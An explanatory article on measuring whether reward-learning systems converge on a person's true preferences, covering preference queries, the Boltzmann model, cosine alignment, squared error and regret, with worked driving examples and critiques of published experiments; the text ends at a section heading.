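# How to measure whether a reward-learning system is converging on a person's true preferences

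## How a reward function is learned and what there is to measure

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers a person's preferences from their behaviour or judgements. The program learns a reward function, which is a rule that gives each behaviour a number, higher for behaviour the person likes more. A robot or software can then look for the behaviour with the highest number. Engineers use reward learning when they cannot write the rule by hand. Most passengers recognise good driving, for example, but few could say how much extra speed would make up for being one metre closer to the car in front.

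*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), divides what people can supply into demonstrations, goals and preferences. Demonstrations are often hard to give, since few people can steer a robot arm with many joints through a task. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that people also struggle to rate a single action with a number. Their method shows the person two trajectories, each a complete run of behaviour such as a car's path over five seconds, and asks which is better. Each such question is called a query.

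The learner revises its estimate of the person's preferences after every answer. Researchers have several ways to measure whether that estimate is approaching the person's true preferences. An estimate can score well on one measure and badly on another, so it matters which conclusions each measure can support.

### One passenger, one car, three features

Suppose that three features of a ride matter to a passenger: the average speed as a share of the limit (φ₁), the average distance from the centre of the lane in metres (φ₂), and the smallest gap to another car in tens of metres (φ₃). The usual model makes her reward a weighted sum of these:

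R = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃

Let her true weights, w*, be (1, −1, 2), so she likes speed, dislikes drifting and likes a wide gap. These numbers are meaningful only with their units. If we measure the gap in metres, its weight drops from 2 to 0.2, even though her preferences haven't changed.

The car shows her two trajectories. In A it stays behind a truck, with features (0.6, 0.1, 0.9). In B it overtakes, with features (1.0, 0.5, 0.4). A's reward is 0.6 − 0.1 + 1.8 = 2.3 and B's is 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, so she prefers A.

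Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used this linear form in a driving simulator with four features: distance to the closest lane, speed, heading angle and distance to the other vehicles. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) uses the same form. If the weight on speed is positive, faster is always better, so the model can't represent a passenger who likes a moderate speed unless the designer adds a feature for it. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, describes a similar limitation with a physical robot that plays a kind of mini-golf. Under a linear reward, the best shots always lay near the corners of the area the robot could reach, even when the player's favourite target lay elsewhere.

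### What one answer changes

The learner receives the features of A and B and the passenger's answer, but not w*. The difference φ(A) − φ(B), written ψ, is (−0.4, −0.4, 0.5) here. If the passenger never makes a mistake, she picks A exactly when w*·ψ is positive, so her answer reveals only the sign of w*·ψ.

That sign divides the space of possible weights in two along a plane through the origin. Every w with w·ψ below zero would have produced the other answer, so the learner discards it. It discards the weights (3, −1, 1), which describe somebody who cares more about speed, because they give −0.3. It keeps (2, −1, 1), which give 0.1. After several answers, the remaining weights are the overlap of several half-spaces, which Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, call the feasible set.

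Real people make mistakes, and this scheme can't absorb one. A single slip on the first query would discard the true weights for good. Most work therefore uses the Boltzmann model, in which the person picks the better option with a probability that rises with the difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B | w) = exp(β R(A)) / (exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·ψ))

The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the passenger picks the better option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows without limit, her probability of picking the better option approaches 1. With β = 1 and a reward difference of 1.0 in A's favor, she picks A about 73 times in 100. For two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model from statistics.

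*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the Boltzmann model from a single assumption, that a person's choices achieve a given expected reward. Of all the probability distributions that satisfy this assumption, the Boltzmann model has the most entropy, meaning it adds the least structure beyond the assumption itself. A higher expected reward corresponds to a higher β. This derivation justifies the formula as a modest default, but it is not evidence that people behave this way.

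The learner now has what it needs to update its beliefs. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible weights before any answer, and after each answer applies Bayes' rule:

new p(w) ∝ P(answer | w) × old p(w)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the learner multiplies and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The result is the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next query. Multiplying answer by answer assumes, as Bıyık states, that each answer depends only on the current query and on w. This assumption fails if the passenger grows tired or changes her mind halfway through.

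Suppose the learner considers only three candidates, equally likely at the start, and β is 1. The second query offers a slower ride with a wider gap, ψ = (−0.5, 0, 0.5), and she again takes the cautious option.

| Candidate weights | w·ψ, query 1 | Probability of her answer | Posterior | w·ψ, query 2 | Probability of her answer | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 2), the true weights | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.435 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.593 |
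| (2, −1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.312 | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.258 |
| (3, −1, 1) | −0.3 | 0.426 | 0.253 | −1.0 | 0.269 | 0.149 |

If she had been a perfect answerer and the learner had known it, two queries would have ruled out every candidate except the true weights. Under the Boltzmann model, the wrong candidates lose probability slowly, but a mistaken answer does limited harm. A mistake on the first query would have cut the probability of the true weights from a third to about a fifth, and later answers could raise it again.

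Real learners have a continuum of candidates and work with samples. Bıyık and Sadigh drew 1,000 samples at a time from the posterior and used their average as the estimate, ŵ. Averaging the candidates in the table the same way gives about (1.56, −1, 1.59), which matches none of the three. To speed up the sampling, they also replaced the Boltzmann probability with a simpler function that gives the same probability to all weights that agree with an answer. On the first query, this function would keep the first two candidates equally probable and multiply the third by 0.74. A learner's estimate therefore depends on its approximations as well as on the answers.

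### The free scale of the weights

Multiplying the passenger's weights by ten gives A a reward of 23 and B a reward of 13. She still prefers A, and every other pair of trajectories keeps its order, so the best trajectory doesn't change. This is true for any positive multiplier, so error-free answers cannot distinguish w* from 10w*, however many she gives. They give information about the weight vector's direction but not its length. With a finite stock of trajectories, they don't even fix the direction, because all the directions in a narrow cone will usually produce the same answers to every possible query.

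*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) generalises this by grouping together all reward functions that would produce the same data. Even with unlimited data, a learner may settle on any member of the group that contains the true reward function. This ambiguity is harmless if every member leads to the same best behaviour and the reward function is needed only to find that behaviour. Rescaling the reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, as do some less obvious changes such as potential shaping, which alters the reward of single steps. "Converging on the true preferences" can therefore only mean converging on the right group. When the ambiguity is harmless, a measure that penalises differences within the group will report errors that have no consequences.

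In the Boltzmann model, a longer weight vector describes a more consistent person. With β = 1, the passenger picks A 73% of the time under the weights w*, 88% under 2w*, and nearly always under 10w*. But β and the vector's length enter the formula only as a product, so her answers alone can't show how much of her consistency comes from each. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that researchers need a calibration reward function, one they already know, before they can estimate β.

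Most learners avoid the problem by constraining some of the model's parameters. Bıyık and Sadigh in effect set β to 1 and allow only weight vectors of length 1 or less. In the example ψ has length 0.755, so no permitted w gives either answer a probability above 0.68. The model therefore can't represent a passenger who would choose A 99 times in 100, unless the designer measures the features in smaller units, which makes the numbers in ψ larger. With the gap in metres instead of tens of metres, ψ has length 5.03 and the maximum probability rises to just above 0.99.

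Fixing β is also standard practice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses human comparisons to tune language models. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that a fixed β treats every departure from the reward as uniform noise, even though some departures are systematic biases. It instead lets β vary between comparisons. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that setting β too high is especially damaging to the inferred reward.

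### The simulated-user test

We knew the passenger's true weights above only because we made them up for the example. Experimenters likewise draw a true weight vector at random, hide it from the learner, and write a program, called a simulated user, that answers queries according to those weights, with or without random errors. After each answer, they use the chosen measure to compare the learner's estimate with the hidden weights and record the result. A plot of these results against the number of answers is called a learning curve. Some weight vectors are easier to find than others, so experimenters repeat the run with new random weight vectors and average the curves.

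Bıyık and Sadigh averaged ten runs with noisy simulated users on an artificial system, and used error-free simulated users for driving and four other tasks. Wilde and colleagues drew 71 weight vectors for a driving task with ten features and combined each with four settings of how readily the user pushes an answer slider to its end, for 284 runs per method. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, for 3 to 15 features. It gave each simulated person 5 to 50 comparisons and reported the mean and spread over 50 simulated people.

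An average of this kind describes the population the experimenter sampled. If the car passenger's weights were sampled evenly between −1 and 1, half the simulated passengers would enjoy drifting out of the lane and half would want the gap as small as possible. Real passengers are far less varied. When Bıyık and Sadigh put driving queries to ten people, the learned preferences were very close to one another, though two people were somewhat more tolerant of collisions or near-misses. A learner that does well across all directions may therefore not be the quicker one in the small region that contains real passengers' preferences.

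The experimenters could not compute the distance to w* for those ten people, because nobody knew w*. Asking a person for her weights does not help, since the method is meant for people who cannot state them. A true w* may also not exist. Wilde and colleagues note that a real user may not fit the model, because she may consider features the robot lacks, not add features up linearly, or be unsure. Bıyık and Sadigh reported that 70 queries were enough for safe and sensible driving, but that is a judgement about the driving and does not show how close the learned weights were to w*.

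The same obstacle exists outside driving. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the common workaround, which is to train a system on the learned reward and have people judge what it produces. This is expensive, and the outcome depends on many incidental choices in the training. The evaluation also relies on human approval, as the reward learning did, so errors in the learning are likely to recur in the evaluation. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) argues that tests against a known reward are useful for comparing algorithms but of little use for judging a reward learned in the real world, where the true reward is by definition unavailable. Experimenters still widely use simulated users because they have no other way to check an estimate directly.

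### Five kinds of measure

Closeness of weights is how similar ŵ is to w*, usually measured by cosine alignment, the cosine of the angle between them. Reward obtained is measured by regret, the true reward the car loses by following the best trajectory under ŵ instead of the best one under w*. Prediction of answers is measured by the probability the learner gave to answers it never saw in training, which doesn't require w* and so works with real people. Distance between reward functions, such as the EPIC distance from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), compares the whole functions and ignores differences that cannot change the best behaviour. Agreement in ranking is how closely two sources of preference match in the order they give trajectories. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced such a measure for a person and a reward function, and *Specifying Reward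 Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) applied it to a learned and a known reward because finding the best behaviour in its environments was intractable.

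## Cosine alignment in the driving-simulator experiments

Cosine alignment measures how closely the learner's estimate points in the same direction as the true weights:

m = (w*·ŵ) / (|w*| |ŵ|)

The numerator multiplies the weights feature by feature and adds up the products. The denominator divides out the lengths, so ŵ and 10ŵ get the same score. The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when the preferences are exactly opposite. This suits comparison data, which don't determine the length of w*.

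Later papers credit the measure to Sadigh and colleagues, whose method constructs each query so that either answer will rule out as many candidate weights as possible. Sadigh tested the method on a simulated highway in her doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017). The reward had five features: distance from the edge of the road, position in the lane, speed, heading and closeness to another car. A simulated user answered without error, and Sadigh computed m after every answer. One baseline learner drew two weight vectors from the posterior and showed the best trajectory for each, without checking how informative the pair would be. Another searched a fixed sample of queries instead of constructing new ones.

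Sadigh's method scored higher than both. She also ran a test in which queries could use any difference in features, including differences no car could produce. Choosing informative queries still helped in that test, but constructing them no longer worked better than selecting them from a fixed sample. The ranking of two learners can therefore depend on the test problem even when the measure stays the same.

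### From scores to angles

Suppose the true weights are (0.8, 0.6, 0), which have length 1. After a few answers, the learner's estimate is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The products of the matching weights add up to 0.40 + 0.30 + 0 = 0.70 and the estimate has length 0.866, so m is 0.70 / 0.866, or about 0.81. After more answers, the estimate is (0.7, 0.6, 0.1). The products add up to 0.92 and the length is 0.927, so m is about 0.99. The early estimate is 36 degrees from the true weights, and the later one is about 7 degrees from them.

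If the feature differences ψ are equally likely to point in any direction, the share of comparisons on which ŵ and w* favour different trajectories is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. The early estimate would then get 20% of comparisons wrong and the later one 4%. These figures are only a rough guide, because real cars don't produce feature differences evenly in all directions. They also don't measure how much reward the wrong choices lose, and in later experiments cosine alignment predicted that loss poorly.

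Values of m bunch together near 1. An m of 0.90 corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees, 0.99 to 8 degrees and 0.999 to 2.6 degrees. The step from 0.99 to 0.999 removes about two thirds of the remaining angle but is almost invisible on a learning curve. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) encountered this problem in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* when they tested whether a learner should receive a demonstration before or after its queries. They used only one demonstration because extra ones tended to raise m for both orders, leaving hardly any difference to measure. Plotting the angle, or 1 − m on a logarithmic scale, would keep such differences visible.

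### Two formulas with the same name

The learner's posterior, usually a set of samples, can be reduced to one score in two ways. One is to average the samples into ŵ and compute its cosine with the true weights. The other is to compute the cosine for each sample and average the results.

Suppose all the samples have length 1, and half lie 60 degrees to one side of w* and half 60 degrees to the other. Their sideways parts cancel, so their average points along w* and its cosine with w* is 1. Each sample's own cosine with w* is 0.5, so the average of the cosines is 0.5.

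For samples of length 1, the average cosine equals the cosine of the average multiplied by the length of the average vector. That length is close to 1 when the samples agree and close to 0 when they scatter, so the average cosine can be low because the learner is wrong or because it is unsure. A tight cluster of samples 30 degrees from the truth scores 0.87 on both formulas. The split posterior scores 1 on the cosine of the average but 0.5 on the average cosine, so the two formulas rank these posteriors in opposite orders. If the car will act on ŵ alone, the cosine of the average describes the estimate it will use. The average cosine is more informative about how far the posterior as a whole has converged on w*.

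Sadigh's thesis, Bıyık and colleagues, and *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) all use the average cosine. Bıyık and Sadigh cite the 2017 paper for their metric but define it as the cosine of the average. A score of 0.9 in their graphs therefore isn't equivalent to 0.9 in the other three works, and a reader who compares them could mistake a difference in formula for a difference in learning speed.

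### What a guess scores

A score is only informative when compared with that of a random guess. If the true weights can point in any direction, a random guess scores 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√d for d features, which is 0.5 for four features and 0.1 for a hundred. With four features, as in Bıyık and Sadigh's driving task, about one random guess in five scores above 0.5 and one in twenty scores above 0.8. With a hundred features, a score of 0.5 would be five standard deviations above chance.

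The two formulas also give different starting values. Sadigh's prior is uniform over a ball, so the average cosine starts at 0. The cosine of the average is undefined at the start, because the average of that prior is the zero vector, which has no direction. In practice, the average of 1,000 samples is a very short vector in an arbitrary direction, so the first point of a single run can be well above or below 0. Averaging ten runs with four features still leaves a spread of about 0.16 in that first point.

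Chance alignment is much higher when the experimenter draws only positive weights. If each weight is uniform between 0 and 1, all the vectors lie in the same corner of the space. The average product of two independent weights is 1/4 and the average square of one weight is 1/3, so with many features two unrelated vectors have a cosine of about 0.75. With only two features the average is 0.84. A learner that ignores the person and gives every feature the same weight scores about 0.87 with many features, so an alignment of 0.87 after 50 queries in such an experiment may not be evidence of learning.

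For the car passenger with true weights (1, −1, 2), most of the final score also came from the choice of candidates. Her learner considered only three, all of which rewarded speed and a wide gap and penalized drifting. The cosine between their average and her true weights was already 0.89 before her first answer, and her two answers raised it to 0.96. The average of the candidates' individual cosines rose from 0.86 to 0.92.

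### Changing the units changes the score

Suppose the third feature in the earlier example is a distance, and an engineer switches from metres to tens of metres. Its weight must then grow tenfold to express the same preferences. The later estimate, (0.7, 0.6, 0.1), becomes (0.7, 0.6, 1.0), while the true weights stay at (0.8, 0.6, 0) because the third is zero. The rewritten estimate gives every trajectory the same reward as before, so the best trajectory doesn't change. But the estimate's length is now 1.36, so m falls from 0.99 to 0.92 / 1.36, or about 0.68.

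The opposite change can give a bad estimate a high score. If the engineer switches to a unit a tenth as long, the early estimate becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.05) and its score rises from 0.81 to 0.99.

Changing the unit can even reverse the ranking of two learners. An estimate of (1, 0.4, 0) scores 0.97 in either unit, because its third weight is zero. The later estimate scores higher in metres (0.99) but much lower in tens of metres (0.68), even though none of the three reward functions has changed.

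Sadigh's feature for keeping away from the road's edge is proportional to c₁·exp(−c₂d²), where d is the distance to the edge and the designer chooses c₁ and c₂. Doubling c₁ halves the weight needed to express the same dislike of the edge, which shrinks that weight's contribution to m. The uniform prior also depends on the feature's scale, so a different c₁ would have given the learner a different starting belief about preferences.

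Dividing each feature by its standard deviation over a stated set of trajectories is a sensible precaution, because each weight then measures the effect of a typical change in its feature and other researchers can reproduce the score. This doesn't help with features that rise and fall together. In the extreme case where two features are identical, true weights of (1, 0) and estimated weights of (0, 1) give every trajectory the same reward, but their cosine is 0.

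### Mean squared weight error

Mean squared weight error compares the numbers directly:

error = (1/d) Σ (ŵᵢ − w*ᵢ)²

The three differences for the early estimate are −0.3, −0.1 and 0.5, which give an error of 0.117. The later estimate has an error of 0.007, so it is better by both measures here.

Cosine and squared error disagree once the lengths differ. Multiplying the later estimate by ten leaves its cosine at 0.99 and its choices unchanged but raises its squared error to 22.9. An estimate of (0.4, 0.3, 0) has exactly the right direction and half the right length, so its cosine is 1, yet its squared error of 0.083 is twelve times that of the later estimate. Squared error also favours estimates close to zero. In this example, an all-zero estimate has an error of 0.33, while a random vector of length 1 has an average error of 0.67.

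Scaling both vectors to length 1 removes the effect of length. The squared error is then (2 − 2m)/d, which gives the same information as the cosine. The unscaled error is useful when length has a meaning. Under the Boltzmann model with a fixed β, a learned weight vector with the right direction but the wrong length gives a wrong estimate of how consistent the person's answers are. Length also matters if the designer has fixed the scale of the weights, for instance by expressing them all in money. Bıyık and Sadigh report no squared weight error, and since they treat length as free, the cosine suits their experiments better. Both measures change with the units of the features.

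### Bıyık and Sadigh's comparison of query methods

The 2017 method needs a long calculation before every query, during which the person has to wait. Bıyık and Sadigh tried to shorten the wait by producing ten queries at a time. They started from 500,000 random pairs of trajectories, kept the 200 that looked most informative individually, and compared four ways of picking ten from those:

- Greedy selection takes the top ten, which are often near-duplicates.
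- Medoid selection sorts the 200 into ten clusters and takes the most central query of each.
- Boundary medoid selection does the same with only the queries on the outer edge of the set.
- Successive elimination repeatedly finds the two most similar queries and drops the less informative one until ten are left.

They compared these with random queries and with the original method, which computes one query at a time.

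Bıyık and Sadigh's artificial system was linear and used the control inputs themselves as features, so vehicle dynamics did not limit the questions a learner could ask. With a simulated user who made Boltzmann errors, the one-at-a-time method needed the fewest queries to reach a given m, and random querying needed the most. The batch methods fell in between. From fewest queries to most, they were successive elimination, boundary medoids, medoids and greedy. In Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, the other three batch methods beat greedy selection, and successive elimination beat medoids, at p < 0.05. For the remaining comparisons, Bıyık and Sadigh could report only p < 0.13, so the full order is less certain than the averages suggest.

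The five other tasks were driving, landing a spacecraft, getting a car up a mountain, swimming and tossing a ball towards baskets. The simulated users answered without error in these tasks, and the methods ranked differently. The one-at-a-time method did poorly on the spacecraft and tossing tasks. Bıyık and Sadigh suggest this may be because its numerical search settled on mediocre queries. Successive elimination was the best batch method for the mountain car and tossing tasks. The batch methods were hard to tell apart on the other three.

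The change of order cannot be attributed to the error-free answers, because the tasks changed at the same time. Separating the two effects would require testing noisy and perfect users on the same task. The learner assumes in both cases that its user makes mistakes, so it treats a perfect user's answers as weaker evidence than they are. The number of mistakes also depends on the questions as well as the simulated user. In Bıyık and colleagues' 2020 experiments, a method that favoured easy questions received fewer wrong answers, especially early on. A gap between two learning curves may therefore partly reflect how hard the questions were.

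The largest difference Bıyık and Sadigh found was in computing time:

| Task | Seconds per query, one at a time | Seconds per query, successive elimination |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79.2 | 5.5 |
| Spacecraft landing | 177.4 | 4.1 |
| Mountain car | 96.4 | 3.8 |
| Swimming | 188.9 | 4.1 |
| Ball tossing | 149.3 | 3.9 |

In ten minutes of computing, the original method would produce seven driving queries and successive elimination about 109. A method that reaches a higher m after a given number of queries can therefore have a much lower m after a given number of minutes. Bıyık and Sadigh concede that the comparison may be biased, since the batch methods searched a pool of trajectories prepared in advance and the original method did not. They argue that the original method would be slow even with such a pool, because it has to resample the posterior after every answer.

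### Judging convergence in ten people

Ten people then answered 150 queries that successive elimination had chosen for driving and ball tossing. Their true reward weights, w*, were unknown, so Bıyık and Sadigh looked at the posterior and the behaviour it produced.

Of the two drivers who tolerated collisions more than the rest, one preferred a collision to leaving the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near-misses, acceptable for the sake of speed. The learner's estimates for these two were also less certain. People differed more in the tossing task. Most aimed for the green basket and three for the red one. Some who wanted green preferred a long throw that missed both baskets to a ball in the red basket, because the long throw was at least an attempt at green. Others were unsure how to compare balls that landed between the baskets, and the learner's posteriors for them stayed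 wide.

The posterior can be wide because the person is undecided or because there were too few queries. It can also be narrow but wrong if the learner has a wrong model of the person.

Bıyık and Sadigh got their figures of 70 queries for driving and 100 for tossing by watching the behaviour that the learned weights produced. In the driving demonstration, however, they fixed the speed and let the system choose only the steering, so an error in the weight on speed could not have affected what they saw.

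Sadigh's thesis contains a more demanding check, which doesn't require knowing anyone's true weights. After answering ten queries, people rated trajectories based on their learned weights and on slightly and heavily altered versions of them. They preferred the trajectories from the learned weights, which suggests that the estimates were at least better than the altered versions. But most people ended up with very similar weights. Sadigh attributes this to the limited features and simulator, and concludes that the study doesn't show the method adapting to individuals. The shared starting distribution may also have contributed, since ten answers can shift it only a limited amount.

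A study by Palan and colleagues shows that two training methods that perform about equally well in simulation can give different results with people. The study compared a robot that learned from five demonstrations with one that learned from one demonstration and 15 queries. These amounts were chosen so that both robots came about equally close to the true reward in simulation. Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm both ways and judged the robot trained with queries significantly better at the task (p = 0.02). Many had struggled to steer the arm, so their demonstrations were presumably worse than the simulated ones. In several cases the robot trained only on demonstrations put too much weight on avoiding an obstacle and never reached for its goal.

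Researchers can also use simulated users to decide when to stop asking real ones questions. Bıyık and colleagues gave each query a cost and stopped when no query was worth that cost. To set the cost, they ran 100 simulated users and looked for the point where three successive values of m lay within a band 0.02 wide. This rule detects only that m has levelled off, so a learner stuck at 0.6 would satisfy it as well as one at 0.98.

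### When two learning curves cross

Suppose two learners have these average scores:

| Queries | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner X | 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Learner Y | 0 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Three common ways of comparing X and Y can give different winners. Y has the higher final value, 0.95 to 0.87. If the winner is whichever reaches a threshold in fewer queries, the result depends on the threshold. X reaches 0.70 after 10 queries and Y after about 19, but only Y reaches 0.90, after about 37. X has the higher average score over the whole run, 0.73 to 0.70, calculated as the area under the curve divided by the number of queries. That result can depend on the length of the experiment. If both curves stayed flat after query 50, Y would overtake X on area at about query 68.

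The choice of measure should depend on how the system will be used. If passengers will tolerate only ten questions, the relevant score is the one at ten questions, and X is better. If the car needs an accurate estimate and can keep asking, Y is better. The area under the curve makes sense when the car is already driving on its current estimate while it learns, because early errors then affect how it drives. Experimenters should choose the measure before they see the curves.

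Palan and colleagues report how many queries a learner needs to reach a chosen threshold of m. A learner that started from one demonstration reached it after 10 queries. Without the demonstration, reaching the same score took 30 queries in driving, 35 in spacecraft landing and 20 in a reaching task. (The figures of 30 and 35 seem inconsistent with the stated run length of 25 queries.) These ratios are easy to understand, but they hold only at the chosen threshold. In the driving task, three demonstrations beat one only during about the first ten queries, so the extra demonstrations would have looked valuable at a low threshold but useless if judged by the final m. In one driving comparison, a learner never reached the threshold, so they could report only that it needs far more than 25 queries. Leaving such runs out of an average would make the slow learner look faster than it is.

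Queries also vary in how much work they require from the person. Palan and colleagues found that ranking three trajectories taught the learner as much as picking the best of five. Both methods used the same number of queries, but ranking required the person to watch two fewer trajectories per query.

Testing both learners on the same true weights also makes small differences between them easier to detect. For example, X might score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65 on three simulated passengers, and Y 0.97, 0.83 and 0.69. Y is ahead with every passenger, by 0.02 to 0.04, but the gap between the averages, 0.80 and 0.83, can look like noise because scores vary by about 0.15 between passengers. A paired test uses the difference for each passenger instead. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for instance, ranks these differences by absolute size and compares the rank totals of the positive and negative ones.

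Points on the same curve are not independent, because each posterior builds on the one before it and a learner that gets lucky early tends to stay ahead for a while. Treating them as separate observations in a paired test therefore makes the p-values too small. Bıyık and Sadigh ran their tests over ten simulations and nine query counts, giving 90 pairs per comparison. Sadigh's t-tests had 1,999 degrees of freedom, so they used 2,000 pairs, which would fit ten runs of 200 queries. A safer procedure reduces each run to one number, such as the area under its curve or its final value, and tests over the ten runs.

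The average curve also hides how much individual runs vary. An average of 0.90 could mean that every simulated passenger is at 0.90, or that half are at 0.99 and half at 0.81. Bıyık and colleagues repeated each of their main simulations 100 times and drew bars of one standard error, most of which are too small to see. With 100 runs, the standard error is a tenth of the spread between runs, so a bar of 0.01 corresponds to a spread of 0.1 between users. The small bars show that the average is known precisely. A passenger about to answer 20 questions would learn more from the share of simulated users who had passed a given score after 20 questions.

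## Reward lost by acting on the estimate: experiments in inverse reinforcement learning

Regret is the true reward lost by acting on the learner's estimate. It is a common score in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward function from observations of somebody performing a task. Ng and Russell proposed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

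The tasks usually involve a sequence of decisions. At each step the demonstrator, whom researchers call the expert, is in some state, such as a square on a grid, and takes an action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. Its value is the total reward it earns on average, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less:

V(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

### Why Abbeel and Ng scored behaviour

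Demonstrations can't single out one reward function. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration because it makes every policy equally good (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024, *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*). Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked for a policy that does about as well as the expert under the expert's reward function, even if the algorithm never finds that function.

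Their argument assumes the reward is a weighted sum of features. The value of a policy is then w*·μ, where w* is the vector of true weights and μ lists the average discounted total of each feature under that policy. If a policy's μ is within a distance ε of the expert's, its value is within ε of the expert's for every weight vector of length 1 or less. The algorithm looks for weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far, computes the best policy for those weights, and repeats until some mixture of its policies has a μ close to the expert's. It uses the weights only to find policies, and they may end up far from w*.

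Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on a 128 by 128 grid divided into 64 regions, about a tenth of which carried a reward. They divided the value of the best policy found by the expert's value and averaged this ratio over 20 grids. A few expert trajectories brought the ratio close to 1, while directly copying the expert's actions required far more. The ratio somewhat overstates the performance a user could expect, because identifying the best of several policies requires the true reward, and a user would have to pick one by inspection.

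In a second experiment by Abbeel and Ng, one of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, one of which was to hit as many cars as possible. Nobody had written down a true reward for these styles, so they could not compute a value and compared features instead. In the collision-seeking style, the driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learned policy spent 32%. Without w*, nobody can calculate how much that difference reduces the reward.

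### Regret on three routes

Let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best policy under the learned reward. With both values calculated under the true reward:

- regret = V(π*) − V(π̂)
- relative regret = regret / V(π*)
- relative reward = V(π̂) / V(π*)

Expected value difference is another name for regret when the environment or the policy involves chance. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011) scored their learners with it in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, and Choi and Kim, Brown and Niekum, and others later did the same.

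Suppose the car passenger can take any of three routes and has true weights of 1 for speed, −1 for drift from the lane centre and 2 for the gap to other cars.

| Route | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | (1.0, 0.3, 0.5) | 1.7 |
| Ring road | (0.8, 0.1, 0.8) | 2.3 |
| Village road | (0.4, 0.2, 0.9) | 2.0 |

The ring road is best. Three estimates of her weights give these results:

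| Estimate | Cosine with w* | Motorway | Ring road | Village road | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, −3, 0.5) | 0.56 | −0.45 | 0.26 | −0.07 | 0 |
| (3.9, −1, 2) | 0.81 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 3.16 | 0 |
| (4.1, −1, 2) | 0.80 | 4.80 | 4.78 | 3.24 | 0.6 |

The estimates in the top two rows are 70 degrees apart, but the car takes the ring road under both, with zero regret. Raising the weight on speed from 3.9 to 4.1 hardly changes the cosine, but the car switches to the motorway and regret rises to 0.6. Regret changes only when the route changes. Zero regret is therefore weak evidence about the weights, although a small enough weight error does limit regret.

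Regret also depends on the scale of the true weights. If they were ten times as large, choosing the same wrong route would give a regret of 6, so users with longer weight vectors have more influence on an average over simulated users. Relative reward removes this effect, but it changes when a constant is added to every route's reward. The motorway scores 1.7 / 2.3, or 0.74. If every route also earned 10 points for arriving, the motorway would score 11.7 / 12.3, or 0.95.

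The motorway scores 0.74 even though it is the worst of the three routes. Subtracting the value of a random choice from both rewards gives a more informative ratio. A random route earns 2.0 on average, so the motorway's score becomes (1.7 − 2.0) / (2.3 − 2.0), or −1, where 0 is the score of a random choice and 1 is that of the best route.

### Loss against the length of the demonstration

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, tested whether a learner could outperform an expert who makes mistakes. Their simulated expert chose actions under a Boltzmann model. The learner inferred a posterior over both the reward function and the expert's consistency, then chose the best action under its estimated reward. They scored each policy by adding up the value it lost from every possible starting state:

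loss(π) = Σₛ [V*(s) − V^π(s)]

V*(s) is the best obtainable value from state s. The experiments compared two versions of the paper's learner with three older methods: linear programming, an earlier Bayesian method and a game-theoretic method called multiplicative weights. Every method received the same demonstration in each of 100 randomly generated environments, and the loss was averaged over those environments. Both versions of the paper's learner drew 10,000 samples with a warm-up of 2,000 steps.

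As the demonstrations grew longer, loss fell markedly for both new learners and less for the older methods. The simpler new learner had a lower loss than the expert in every setting, even when the expert was nearly optimal. This is possible because the expert's mistakes are random, so a learner can infer the expert's goal without copying the mistakes. Multiplicative weights performed close to the expert but never better. A score that measured only similarity to the expert would not have shown the simpler learner's advantage.

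The loss is summed over states, so a state the agent rarely visits counts as much as one it visits constantly. The paper's reviewers objected that this could bias the loss, and Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis agreed that weighting the states differently could change the methods' ranking. After examining their results, they concluded that the simpler learner's policies were strictly better anyway. The obvious alternative is to weight states by how often the best policy visits them, but they considered this problematic for environments where an agent can't get from every state to every other.

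### Expected value difference over a posterior

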